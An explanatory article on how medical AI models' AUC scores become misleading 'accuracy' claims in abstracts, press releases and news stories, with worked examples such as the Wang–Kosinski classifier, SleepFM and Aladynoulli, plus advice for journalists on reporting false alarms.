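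The team also found that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients at the other practices. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) warns that this comparison is no longer randomized and includes only about half of the examined patients. Doctors chose whom to examine, and they probably chose patients whose hearts they were already worried about.

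A rough calculation suggests that 2.33 is too high an estimate of the device's effect. If the examined patients had been typical of their practices, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would have raised the overall rate by only about 2%, too little for the trial to detect. But if they were five times as likely as other patients to be diagnosed with heart failure, the overall rate would have risen by about 12%, which the trial's interval excludes.

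### What each stage of evidence supports

Models usually go through several stages of testing. *Beyond AUC* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026) recommends an order similar to the one below.

| Evidence | What a clinician can conclude | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in the developers' own data | The model ranked those patients well | Whether it works on other patients |
| External validation, including calibration | It ranks similar patients well, and its predicted risks are about right | Whether decisions based on it are better |
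| Utility analysis, such as net benefit | At a given threshold, following the model should be better than treating everyone or no one | Whether staff will follow it, and whether patients will benefit |
| Randomized trial | Introducing the model did or did not change the measured outcome in that setting | Its effect on other outcomes and in other settings |

The transIOTA results take ADNEX to the third stage. A gynaecologist can use them to justify basing a referral on the model's predicted risk, but they don't show that women live longer at hospitals that use ADNEX.

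Many models have not been tested in clinical practice. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a review of models for intensive care, found AUCs from about 0.81 to 0.99, but only a few of the studies tested a model in clinical practice or measured its effect on patients. Some models may not need a trial. Replacing a risk calculator with a better one for the same decision is a smaller change than introducing a new alarm, and a good utility analysis may be enough to justify it.

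A trial can find no benefit even when the model predicts well. TRICORDER tested the stethoscope together with the training, the extra steps and the doctors' habits. A practice that solved the problems in those areas might get a different result, but it would need new evidence to show this.

A successful trial covers only the software version it tested. MASAI used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version's AUC was 0.928. These figures make it unlikely that the newer version is worse at spotting cancer, but they don't show how radiologists would work with it.

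## How AUC becomes "accuracy" between the paper and the headline

Most people who hear about a medical AI model never see its AUC. They see news stories and headlines, written after the researchers have summarised their results in an abstract and a press office has turned the abstract into a release. An AUC of 0.91 can become "91% accuracy" at any of these stages. The best-documented case comes from outside medicine, but the statistics are the same.

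### Faces from a dating site

In September 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a study in which software guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs. A psychology journal published it as *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018). They used 35,326 photographs of 14,776 users of an American dating website, about half of whom were looking for partners of their own sex. An existing face-recognition program turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these to 500 and fitted a logistic regression, which estimated the probability that each person was gay.

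With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. An AUC of 0.91 means that when one gay man and one straight man were picked at random from the site, the gay man had the higher score 91% of the time.

Wang and Kosinski warned in the paper that an AUC of 0.91 does not mean that the software can identify 91% of gay men, or that its results are correct 91% of the time. To show how the software might perform in practice, they drew 1,000 men from their data, 70 of them gay (roughly the share among American men), and ranked them by score. The accuracy column below is calculated from their counts.

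| Men flagged | Gay men among them | PPV | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% | 93.8% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% | 94.6% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% | 92.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | none flagged | 0% | 93.0% |

Wang and Kosinski were less careful in the abstract, where they wrote that with one photograph the classifier "could correctly distinguish between gay and heterosexual men in 81% of cases", without explaining that each case was a pair. They described the result for five photographs as an accuracy of 91%. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) took the 81% as most readers would and objected on his blog that he could get 97% by guessing "straight" for everybody. He then realised that the answer must depend on the population, and checked the paper.

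### What the news made of it

The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, the first news report and one of the best, explained that the 91% applied to pairs of men, one gay and one straight, and that the rate would be much lower outside the laboratory. It also gave the results for the top 100 and top 10. It called the 91% an "accuracy rate", but a reader who finished the article would have known what the number meant.

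Other headlines left out that the 91% figure applied to pairs. The Guardian reported in its subheading that an algorithm had deduced people's sexuality "with up to 91% accuracy". woborders.blog's *Bad science journalism* compared this claim with a warning in the paper that rules it out. The headline on Logo TV's *A Computer Can Tell If You're Gay Just By Looking At Your Face* continued "And It's Right 91% Of The Time", almost word for word the reading that Wang and Kosinski had warned against. Two weeks after the first reports, The Verge published a long correction that attributed much of the hype to misrepresentations of the system's accuracy.

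Several of the more careful accounts describe a test in which the software was given two photographs and chose between them. The Conversation compared this to asking baggage handlers which of two X-rays definitely shows a gun. The comparison is a good way to explain why choosing correctly in 91% of pairs doesn't mean classifying 91% of people correctly. However, the software scored each man separately, and the pairs existed only in the calculation of the AUC.

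Even "91% of pairs" applies only to photographs like those on the dating site. Wang and Kosinski also compared photographs of gay men on Facebook with those of straight men on the dating site, and reported a figure of 74%. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, pointed out that the paper does not make clear what the 74% measures. It may be another AUC.

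### What the critics calculated

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, worked through an example for the general population. If 4% of adults are gay and a classifier correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, it would flag 13.2% of all adults, and only 27% of those would be gay. Even a classifier that found every gay person would need a specificity of about 96% for half of its positive results to be right.

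The calculation is correct, but it uses a hypothetical classifier. Wang and Kosinski's counts allow a closer estimate. At the threshold that flagged 100 of their 1,000 men, sensitivity was 67% and specificity 94%. If 4% of men were gay, the PPV would be about 33% at that threshold and about 64% at the stricter one that flagged 30 men. Gelman and colleagues wrote that the study gave no reason to think that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. That is true if the threshold is low enough to find most gay men. At the stricter threshold, more than half of the men flagged would be gay, provided that the software works as well on other photographs as on those from the dating site.

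They also made their own mistake when they described the software as classifying 70% to 80% of the test images correctly. They appear to have read the AUCs of 0.71 and 0.81 as accuracy. Two of the three are professional statisticians, so journalists' weak mathematics is unlikely to be the only cause of the misreading.

### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski replied in the comments on the woborders.blog post. He agreed that press coverage is often inaccurate and sensational, and said he does not control it. But he thought the blogger had underrated the model. A random 100 men would include about seven who are gay, so finding 47 is nearly seven times better than chance. And since only 70 of the 1,000 men were gay, even a perfect classifier would have been wrong about 30 of the 100 it flagged. Both points are right. They also fit the study's purpose, which was to warn that such software threatens people's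 privacy, because a model can be dangerous to the people it flags without being right about everyone.

The comparison with medicine is weaker. In notes on the study, last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang describe the model's 91% as comparable with the accuracy of mammograms (85%) and modern diagnostic tools for Parkinson's disease (90%). They don't explain whether those percentages are AUCs, sensitivities or something else. Even if all three were AUCs, the mix of people tested would differ. The blogger replied that doctors give diagnostic tests to people with symptoms or risk factors and check positive results in other ways, whereas a government scanning photographs would be testing everyone.

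In the notes, Kosinski and Wang also respond to the objection that calling every man straight would be more accurate than using the model. They accept it, writing that the most accurate model had an accuracy of 91%, while calling everyone straight would give about 93%. They argue, correctly, that accuracy is a poor measure when one group is small. But they didn't need to accept the objection, because the 91% is the AUC, which they had labelled "accuracy" in 2017. By their own counts, flagging the top 30 men gives an accuracy of 94.6%, which is better than calling everyone straight.

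### Siegel's "accuracy fallacy"

Eric Siegel, a consultant and former computer science professor at Columbia University, used the study as his main example in Scientific American's *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus*. In what he calls the "accuracy fallacy", researchers announce high accuracy and disclose only in the technical details that they measured something else, usually AUC. He argues that the pair interpretation makes this easy, because a story about telling two people apart sounds like one about being right. KDnuggets' *Accuracy Fallacy*, another version of the article, lists headlines from Newsweek, The Spectator and the Daily Mail as results of the fallacy.

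Siegel puts most of the blame on researchers, writing that those who use "accuracy" for anything but the share of correct answers are "at best adopting willful ignorance and at worst consciously laying a trap" for the media. Howard, more mildly, called the usage "quite misleading". *Machine learning about sexual orientation* (2017), a case study from the Calling Bullshit course on misleading uses of data, instead faults the first news reports for a "dismal job" of explaining the accuracy and describes the original paper as "pretty clear".

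The two sides are mostly judging different parts of the same paper. The warning and the 1,000-man example are clear, and The Economist's reporter evidently used them. But the abstract is misleading, and it is the part a reporter on a deadline is most likely to read, so Siegel is right that the error began there. He offers no evidence that the researchers meant to deceive journalists, and if they had, they would hardly have included the warning.

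Siegel also misuses the term "false positive rate". He writes that if the model found two-thirds of gay men, it would be wrong more than half the time when it called someone gay, and he describes this as "a high false positive rate". The claim about errors agrees with the paper, where 53 of the 100 flagged men were straight. But the false-positive rate is the share of straight men whom the model flags, which was 53 out of 930, or 6%.

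Siegel also describes a second form of the fallacy, in which researchers report real accuracy but measure it on a test set where half the cases are positive. In an addendum to the article, he gives the example of a program said to spot future bestsellers with 80% accuracy. Its developers had tested it on equal numbers of bestsellers and other books. Outside the test set, only about one book in 200 was a bestseller, so a manuscript that the program picked would have less than a 2% chance of becoming one.

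Siegel's example from psychiatry is a report in The Register that algorithms could help predict the onset of psychosis "with 90% accuracy" from a patient's conversations. He says that result came from ten patients. Nine right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both exactly 90%, the PPV would be 73% in a group like the training group, where 23% developed psychosis. It would be only 22% in the general population, where Siegel puts the rate of psychotic disorders at 3%.

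### Two medical headlines and their papers

Siegel lists dozens of other cases, two of which can be compared with well-known medical papers.

The headline "Google AI Predicts Hospital Inpatient Death Risks with 95% Accuracy" is based on *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, which Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They wrote in the abstract that their models achieved "high accuracy" and listed AUCs in brackets, including 0.93 to 0.94 for predicting deaths in hospital. The headline's 95% matches the AUC at one of the two hospitals for predictions made 24 hours after admission.

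Only about 2% of the patients died in hospital, so predicting that everyone would survive would have been right about 98% of the time. A more useful figure for ward staff, also in the paper, is the number of flagged patients they would have had to assess for each one who went on to die. At the hospital with the AUC of 0.95, this was 7.4 (a PPV of about 14%), compared with 14.3 for an existing type of warning score. Nearly halving the work is a real achievement, but "95% accuracy" doesn't convey it. A high AUC for predicting death is also not unusual. In *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, Harrell describes an older score that used only standard laboratory tests and logistic regression and had an AUC of 0.87 for death within 30 days, though in a different mix of patients.

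The other case is a model from Vanderbilt University that, according to press reports, predicted suicide risk "with 84 to 92% accuracy within one week of a suicide event". Colin Walsh, Jessica Ribeiro and Joseph Franklin described it in 2017 in *Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempts Over Time Through Machine Learning*. They too wrote that their algorithms "accurately predicted" the outcome, in this case future suicide attempts, and then reported an AUC of 0.84, a PPV of 79% and a sensitivity of 95%.

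Those figures come from 5,167 patients whose records all contained a code for self-injury. Reviewers judged that 3,250 of them (63%) had attempted suicide. They classed the rest as accidental injuries, self-injury without intent to die, or cases that were unclear from the records. The PPV and sensitivity imply an accuracy of about 81%, so "84% accuracy" is nearly right for this group. But flagging every patient would have given a PPV of 63%, and the model raised that to 79%. In an ordinary clinic, where attempts are rare, the PPV would be far lower. The 92% came from an easier comparison, between people who had attempted suicide and general hospital patients.

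In this case, the AUC became "accuracy" before it reached any journalist. A press release from Florida State University, where Ribeiro and Franklin worked, said machine learning could predict suicide attempts up to two years ahead with 80% to 90% accuracy.

Both papers therefore support part of Siegel's charge. Their abstracts put "accuracy" or "accurately" directly before an AUC, which could lead readers to treat the two as the same. But both label the AUC correctly, and scientists often use "accurate" loosely to mean that a model predicts well. A press officer who knew what an AUC is could have written a correct release from either abstract.

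Siegel collected cases that illustrate his argument, so his list can't show how common the fallacy is. Machine Learning Times reissued his article, *Accuracy Fallacy*, in 2024, and the editor added a note that the problem was "alive and well".

### Delphi-2M, 2025

A more recent medical model, Delphi-2M, attracted a different kind of exaggeration. It takes a person's diagnoses so far, with their age at each, and estimates which diagnoses will come next and when, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen, the German Cancer Research Centre and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory trained it on about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank and tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark. Their paper, *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025.

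In the British data, the average AUC across diseases was about 0.76, falling to about 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The researchers compared people of the same sex and similar age, which makes 0.76 more impressive than it would be for a mixed group of adults. An AUC of 0.76 is still far from enough to know which diseases someone will get. If 1% of people develop a disease and the scores form bell curves, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the people who stay free of it would catch about 39% of those who develop it, and 96% of the warnings would be false.

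Two claims in the researchers' abstract changed as the news spread. The first was that Delphi-2M predicts disease rates with accuracy "comparable" to that of existing single-disease models. (Here, too, "accuracy" mostly means AUC.) The second was that it can estimate the burden of disease for up to 20 years by simulating how people's health might develop.

ICT&health's *New AI model predicts risk of 1,200+ diseases years in advance* (2025) kept the first claim intact, reporting that for many conditions the model performed about as well as specialised tools such as QRisk. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI model is capable of predicting the risk of a thousand diseases* (2025) reported "greater accuracy than existing technologies" and attributed this to the researchers. A doctor deciding whether to replace a heart-risk calculator needs to know whether the new model is more accurate or only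 about as good. Science Media Centre Spain supplies background to journalists, so an error in its coverage can spread to many stories.

The second claim changed in the university's own publicity. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *New AI Model Can Predict Diseases 20 Years Ahead* (2025), invited readers to imagine a "digital crystal ball" that predicts which diseases we will develop and how badly they will affect us, and said this was a step closer to reality. That image implies predictions about one person, but an estimate of the burden of disease over 20 years describes a large group.

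Scientific American reprinted Conroy's (2025) *Nature* news story under the headline *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop in 20 Years*. "May" is a fair hedge, but "which" still implies a forecast for an individual. Conroy is more careful in the story itself, reporting that the UK Biobank data recorded only the first time a person had each disease, not how often it returned, and that the researchers still plan to test the model on data from several more countries. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers detail Delphi-2M, an AI model capable of predicting 1,000+ diseases* (2025) gave the horizon as "more than a decade", which is closer to the period for which the paper reports an AUC.

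None of these headlines presents an AUC as a percentage of correct answers, but they also don't report how well the model predicts. Their only numbers are 1,000 diseases and 20 years. The 2017 headlines gave a performance figure, 91%, and readers could look up what it meant.

### Studies of abstracts, press releases and news

Individual cases can show where a number's meaning changed, but not how often this happens. Three larger studies provide evidence on some of the steps between paper and headline.

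The abstract is the first step from paper to headline. Graham and colleagues analysed 1,200 abstracts and found 12% more promotional language in those that reported an AUC than in those that didn't. This doesn't show that reporting an AUC leads researchers to promote their work, because papers with an AUC may more often introduce a new model, and people tend to praise what they have built. An abstract that calls a model "groundbreaking" can also still describe its AUC correctly.

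In a 2014 *BMJ* paper, Petroc Sumner and colleagues studied the next two stages. They compared 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the article's, causal claims where the article had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals.

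| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These large differences support the view that much exaggeration in the news begins at universities. The study was observational, so the releases may not have caused all of it. Some research may be so easy to overstate that press officers and journalists do it independently. But journalists often write from press releases, and when a release didn't exaggerate, the news story usually didn't either. Sumner and colleagues also found little sign that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, which suggests that universities could be more careful without losing publicity.

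O'Keeffe and colleagues (2021) examined more than 1,100 news stories about five tests for detecting disease early in healthy people, including AI for dementia and the Apple Watch's check for an irregular heartbeat. Of these stories, 97% mentioned benefits and 37% mentioned harms. False alarms are one of the main harms of testing healthy people, and reporting an AUC as "accuracy" leaves them out. A reader who thinks a test is right 91% of the time, and has not heard about false alarms, has little reason to ask how many positive results are wrong.

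None of the three studies measured how often news stories misstate an AUC. Sumner and colleagues did not look at performance figures, and a story can leave out harms without getting any number wrong. To measure how often these errors occur, researchers would have to sample papers that report an AUC, including papers that were covered accurately or not covered at all, and trace each figure through the abstract, press release and news stories.

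## How to explain AUC to lay readers

Journalists and press officers who explain an AUC usually use one of five wordings. The table applies each to an AUC of 0.80. The counts in the last row also assume that 1% of people are ill and that the scores form bell curves. The third column lists likely misreadings, based on judgement rather than experiment.

| Wording | What is true | What readers are likely to infer | What is missing |
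|---|---|---|---|
| "80% accurate" | The model ranks 80% of pairs correctly | 80% of people get the right result | The pairs, and the share of correct results at a real threshold |
| "0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is perfect, and this model scored 0.8" | The position on the scale | The model is good enough to use | What the scale measures, and how hard the comparison was |
| "Given one person with the disease and one without, the model gives the first a higher score 80% of the time" | This is the definition | Doctors face such pairs | Missed cases and false alarms |
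| "Right 80% of the time" | Only that 80% of pairs are in the right order | 80% of the model's predictions come true | The pairs |
| "Among 1,000 people, the model would find about 5 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly flag 99 others" | What happens at one threshold in one population | The same counts apply everywhere | How the model does at other thresholds |

Writers use the same wordings for the concordance index, which extends AUC to events that take time.

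### SleepFM and the missing pairs

SleepFM, a model from Stanford Medicine, uses recordings of one night's sleep in a laboratory, including brain waves, heartbeat and breathing, to predict which diseases a person will develop. The university's news release, *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep* (Bai, 2026), reports a concordance index of 0.85 for dementia, 0.81 for heart attack and 0.89 for Parkinson's disease.

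Bai also explains the measure as the ability to predict which of two people will have an event first. James Zou, one of the senior researchers, then explains in two sentences that the model ranks pairs of people by who will have, say, a heart attack earlier, and that an index of 0.8 means the prediction is "concordant with what actually happened" in 80% of cases.

The two sentences are a good explanation when read together, but the second can be quoted without the first, and then it sounds as if 80% of the model's predictions come true. Within a day, HealthDay's *Sleep lab data can predict illnesses years earlier, study finds* (2026) quoted the second sentence, left out the pairs, and added that an index of 0.8 or higher shows the model can predict disease accurately. HealthDay quoted Zou correctly, so a fact-checker comparing the quotation with the release would have found no error. A safer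 release would have put the pair and the percentage in the same sentence.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters that the explanation leaves out the pairs. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients will develop dementia, the scores form bell curves, and the index of 0.85 can be treated as an AUC. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the other patients would catch 57% of those who develop dementia. Only about one in ten flagged patients would develop it, far fewer than a reader might expect from "85% of the time".

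Other writers kept the comparison between two people. SciTechDaily described the index as how often the model correctly predicts which of two people will have a health event first. In the newsletter *One night of sleep can predict 130 diseases*, Hess asked readers to imagine picking one person who developed the disease and one who didn't. Strictly, that describes AUC; the concordance index also counts pairs in which both people developed the disease. But if 5% of people get a disease and researchers follow everyone to the end, those pairs make up only about one in 40 of the pairs the index counts, so Hess's version is precise enough for a general reader.

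Dennstädt, in *SleepFM*, an article for the German technology site heise, used a scale instead, in which 0.70 to 0.80 is "good", anything higher is "very good" to "excellent", and 1.0 is perfect. The article doesn't mention that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A reader who assumes that the scale starts at zero will think a model with an AUC of 0.75 is three-quarters of the way to perfect, when it is only halfway between a coin toss and perfect. Like the labels in medical papers, these also take no account of who was in the comparison.

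Even a well-worded pair comparison can mislead readers, because some pairs are easy to rank from age or sex. The largest group of patients used to train SleepFM ranged in age from 2 to 96, and age alone is enough to rank a small child below a 90-year-old for dementia. SleepFM's index for prostate cancer was 0.89. If half of the people without prostate cancer are women, a model that used only sex would rank half of the pairs correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUC of 0.75.

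Dennstädt reports that SleepFM did significantly better than models using only information such as age, sex and body mass index, so the sleep recordings seem to add something. Readers can't tell how much, because the release does not give the performance of such a simple model on the same patients.

DW's *How AI can detect health risks* (2026) gave no figure, only "medium to high accuracy", but it was more helpful about the patients, explaining that doctors had usually referred them for sleep problems and that they probably lived in richer areas. Quill's *Sleep patterns could predict risk for dementia, cancer and stroke, study suggests* (2026), for Fox News, also left out the index, but it quoted an outside doctor, Harvey Castro, on the main limitation: "Ranking risk isn't the same as predicting outcomes." His explanation is clearer than most definitions of AUC, though it doesn't help a reader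 judge how well SleepFM ranks people.

The problem with the word "accurate" was less obvious. Bai wrote that SleepFM could predict 130 conditions with "reasonable accuracy", and The Stanford Daily's *AI predicts future disease risk using sleep patterns* (2026) said that it could "accurately predict" them. The newspaper's wording matched the researchers' abstract, which used "accurately" for every condition with an index of at least 0.75. The number of conditions therefore depends on a cut-off the researchers chose, and a higher one would have given a shorter list.

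### Hundreds of diseases and few figures

The main multi-disease model in the news in the summer of 2026 was Aladynoulli, which uses medical records and genetic risk to predict 348 diseases. Much of its publicity called it "accurate" without giving the AUC.

Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data*, a release from one of the institutions behind the model, quotes a senior researcher who calls its predictions "very accurate". It also says the model predicts colorectal cancer in the coming year with "very high accuracy", but gives no figure. Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* calls the patterns the model finds "strongly predictive". WBUR's *New AI health predictor tool* (2026), a short text accompanying a radio interview, mentions hundreds of diseases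 but not how well the model predicts any of them.

The habit extends to other models. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape* (2026) describes software that estimates body fat and disease risk from the shape of the abdomen. It says accuracy "remained high across all groups" of patients but names no measure, so readers can't tell whether "accuracy" means an AUC, the share of correct results or something else. This wording avoids the false precision of "91% accurate" but leaves readers with nothing to check.

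*Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), written for cancer specialists, reports that the Aladynoulli model had an AUC of 0.782 for predicting breast cancer within one year, compared with 0.549 for the Gail model, a long-established risk calculator. A general newspaper could put it this way: if you compare a randomly chosen woman who is diagnosed within a year with one who isn't, the new model gives the first woman a higher risk about 78 times in 100. The older model does so about 55 times in 100, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

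That sentence needs to state the time period. Over ten years, the AUCs were 0.67 and 0.54, so the new model's advantage was much smaller. The Gail model was also designed to predict risk over five years and a lifetime, so one year is a rather unfair test of it.

Even the large one-year difference looks more modest when counted in women. Suppose 30 of 10,000 women will be diagnosed within a year, and each model's threshold wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the scores form bell curves, Aladynoulli would catch about 13 of the 30 and the Gail model about four, each with almost 1,000 false alarms.

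A model that covers many diseases can be wrong about the same person many times. If it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people for each of 348 diseases, someone who develops none of them would get about 35 false alarms on average. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would reduce that to three or four. Journalists who present the number of diseases as an achievement should therefore ask how many warnings an ordinary patient would receive.

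### Do counts help readers?

Psychologists have done many experiments on "natural frequencies", which are counts given together with the group they come from, such as "70 of the 100 sick people". In percentages, 1% of the invented clinic's 10,000 patients have the disease, and the model flags 70% of them and 10% of everyone else. In natural frequencies, 100 of the 10,000 patients have the disease, and the model flags 70 of them and 990 of the other 9,900. Either version is enough to calculate the PPV, but the second requires much less arithmetic.

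In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems of this kind about real medical tests. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time when the numbers were given as probabilities and 46% when they were given as natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis of two decades of research, by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, found a similar pattern, with averages of about 4% correct for probabilities and 24% for natural frequencies.

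The improvement is large, yet most people still got the answer wrong, so journalists should print the answer along with the counts. For the clinic, the answer is that about one flagged person in 15 has the disease.

Percentages are sometimes clearer than counts. Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz randomly assigned 2,944 American adults to see tables of drugs' benefits and harms in different formats, and reported in 2011 that people understood percentages slightly better than counts out of 1,000. Their tables showed one rate at a time, so readers did not have to combine a prevalence with two error rates. This suggests that a sentence like "7% of the people flagged have the disease" works without counts, as long as it names the group. Counts are most useful when a story has to show how cases, alarms and missed cases relate to each other.

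Participants in these experiments answered questions about PPVs and treatment effects, not AUC. The results don't show whether readers understand a pair comparison better than a scale, or how many clinicians think an AUC of 0.90 means the model is right 90% of the time. An experiment could test the five wordings by giving each group of readers one of them and asking how many of 100 flagged people have the disease. The right answer would be "I can't tell" for every wording except the counts.

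### When a paper doesn't give enough for a count

A reporter can't work out how many correct and false alarms a test would produce from the AUC alone, because those numbers depend on the threshold and on how common the disease is. If the paper gives sensitivity and specificity at a usable threshold, the reporter can combine them with the disease's prevalence to calculate both numbers for 10,000 people like those who would take the test.

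The prevalence should be that of the people who would be tested, and finding it often requires looking outside the paper. Many studies include a far higher proportion of sick people than a clinic would see, so using their prevalence would make the alarms look much more reliable than they are. For a model that predicts future disease, the prevalence must also cover the same period as the prediction.

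The result is still an estimate, because sensitivity and specificity can change with the case mix. A story should describe it as an estimate, preferably after the researchers have checked it. The bell-curve calculations for SleepFM and Aladynoulli are even rougher. They can help a reporter decide what to ask, but they shouldn't appear in a story as findings, especially because the researchers have the data to produce real counts.

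Counts can also mislead when someone chooses a flattering population. At the same threshold, the invented model's PPV was 7% among the clinic's ordinary patients and 88% on a specialist ward. A company could truthfully advertise the 88% while selling the model for use on ordinary patients, so the count has to come with a description of the people it covers.

### The same result, written badly and well

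Here is how a news story might report the results of the clinic's model, which had an AUC of 0.90.

| | Misleading | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | AI detects disease with 90% accuracy | AI test finds 7 in 10 cases, but most alarms are false |
| One sentence | The model correctly identified people with the disease 90% of the time. | Among 10,000 people, 100 of them sick, the model would find 70 of the sick and wrongly flag 990 others. |
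| Short paragraph | A new AI model can detect the disease with 90% accuracy, a level that experts consider excellent. The tool could soon help doctors catch the disease before symptoms appear. | If 10,000 people took the test and 100 of them had the disease, the model would flag 1,060 people. Only 70 of those would have the disease, so a positive result would call for a second test. The model would miss 30 cases. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, was 0.90: given one sick and one healthy person, it scores the sick one higher nine times out of ten. Researchers have not yet tested whether using it improves patients' health. |

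The misleading headline happens to be true, because the model's accuracy at this threshold is also about 90%, but readers would not learn from it that most alarms are false. The misleading sentence is false, because the model finds 70% of the people with the disease, not 90%.

The better headline is also slanted, because "Most alarms are false" sounds like a failure. Finding 70% of cases by retesting 11% of people could be a good result if the follow-up test is cheap and safe. "AI narrows search for disease to one person in nine" would be equally true and much more positive. Which headline is fairer depends on what happens to the 990 people, so the story should describe the follow-up test near the top.

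### Questions for the researchers

Answering six questions would fill most of the gaps in the SleepFM and Aladynoulli coverage. The last column shows what a reader could learn about SleepFM from the Stanford release and the news stories described above.

| Question | Reason for asking | Answer for SleepFM |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did you test the model on? | Easy comparisons raise the AUC | Mostly sleep-clinic patients, with ages from 2 to 96 in the largest group |
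| At what score or risk would a doctor act? | AUC covers every threshold, but a clinic has to choose one | None |
| Of every 100 people it flags, how many are false alarms, and how many cases does it miss? | AUC gives neither number | None |
| When the model predicts a 20% risk, do about 20 in 100 people get the disease? | A model can rank people well and still give them risks that are far too high | None |
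| What does it beat, on the same patients? | Age and sex alone can rank people well | Simple models based on age, sex and body mass index, but the release doesn't show by how much |
| Did patients do better when doctors used it? | Good predictions may not change treatment | Not yet known, since SleepFM is still in research settings |

If there is time for only one question, the one about false alarms is probably the most useful. Researchers can't answer it without choosing a threshold and a population, so their answer also covers two of the other questions. If they have chosen neither, the model is probably at an early stage, and the story should make that clear.

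Existing guidance for health journalists makes some of the same points. Fink's *Is AI making health care more human?* reports on a talk by the journalist LaVonne Roberts at the Association of Health Care Journalists' 2025 conference. Roberts advised reporters to ask what problem a tool solves, how people handled that problem without AI, how the tool fits into clinical work, what evidence supports it and how it fails.

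Roberts's question about failure is a good way to start a conversation about false alarms, but a researcher could answer it by mentioning poor image quality. A request for a number out of 100 is harder to evade. Her question about clinical work belongs on any list, and the six in the table don't quite cover it. In the British trial of the AI stethoscope, for example, some practices used the device less because it added steps.

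As an example of strong evidence, Roberts cites a language model from New York University that predicted hospital readmissions better than doctors did. The comparison in the *Nature* paper involved only six doctors and 20 cases. It tested predictions, so it doesn't show that fewer patients returned to hospital.

A tip sheet from The Journalist's Resource gives advice that is partly wrong. The reporter and journalism professor Hilke Schellmann recommends checking that a tool's accuracy is between 90% and 100%. The tip sheet doesn't define accuracy, and the rule is unreliable under the usual definition, the share of cases classified correctly. ADNEX would fall short of the threshold, with an accuracy of 79%, although its net benefit was higher than operating extensively on everyone or on no one. A useless program that predicted survival for every hospital patient would meet it.

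Schellmann's reasoning is better than the number she gives. She points out that companies usually report results from their own data, so a poor result is a serious warning, but a good one doesn't show how the tool will perform elsewhere. She also advises reporters to ask about the demographics of the people in the data. Both points apply whatever measure a company quotes.

Neither guide covers whether predicted risks match outcomes. That is a serious omission for models such as Aladynoulli, which are meant to give people an estimate of their disease risk.

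### Should a news story include the AUC at all?

Journalists can reasonably leave the AUC out of a story. Explaining it takes at least a sentence, many readers will still take it for the share of correct answers, and it doesn't give patients anything to act on. If there is room for only one number, the share of alarms that are false would be more useful. The experiments on natural frequencies support reporting that share directly, since they found that even doctors struggle to work it out themselves.

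A common reason for reporting AUC is that it lets readers compare a new model with existing tests. This works when researchers test both on the same patients, as they did with Aladynoulli (0.782) and the Gail model (0.549). The difference between those AUCs doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so a company can't improve it by picking a convenient one. People often give the same reason when the AUCs come from separate studies, but then a difference in the patients can easily outweigh a difference between the models. Most readers would learn more from the number of cases each model finds with the same number of false alarms, if the paper reports it.

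A second reason to include the AUC is that many papers report little else, which leaves a journalist who omits it with only vague phrases like "very accurate". The AUC is better because a doctor or another reporter can look it up in the paper and see what it measured.

The AUC should stay out of the headline and the opening paragraphs. It can be useful further down if the same sentence explains it as the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. The older test's AUC should appear beside it. If the paper gives no counts and no comparison with another test, the story should still include the AUC and tell readers that the researchers have not reported how many of the model's alarms would be false.
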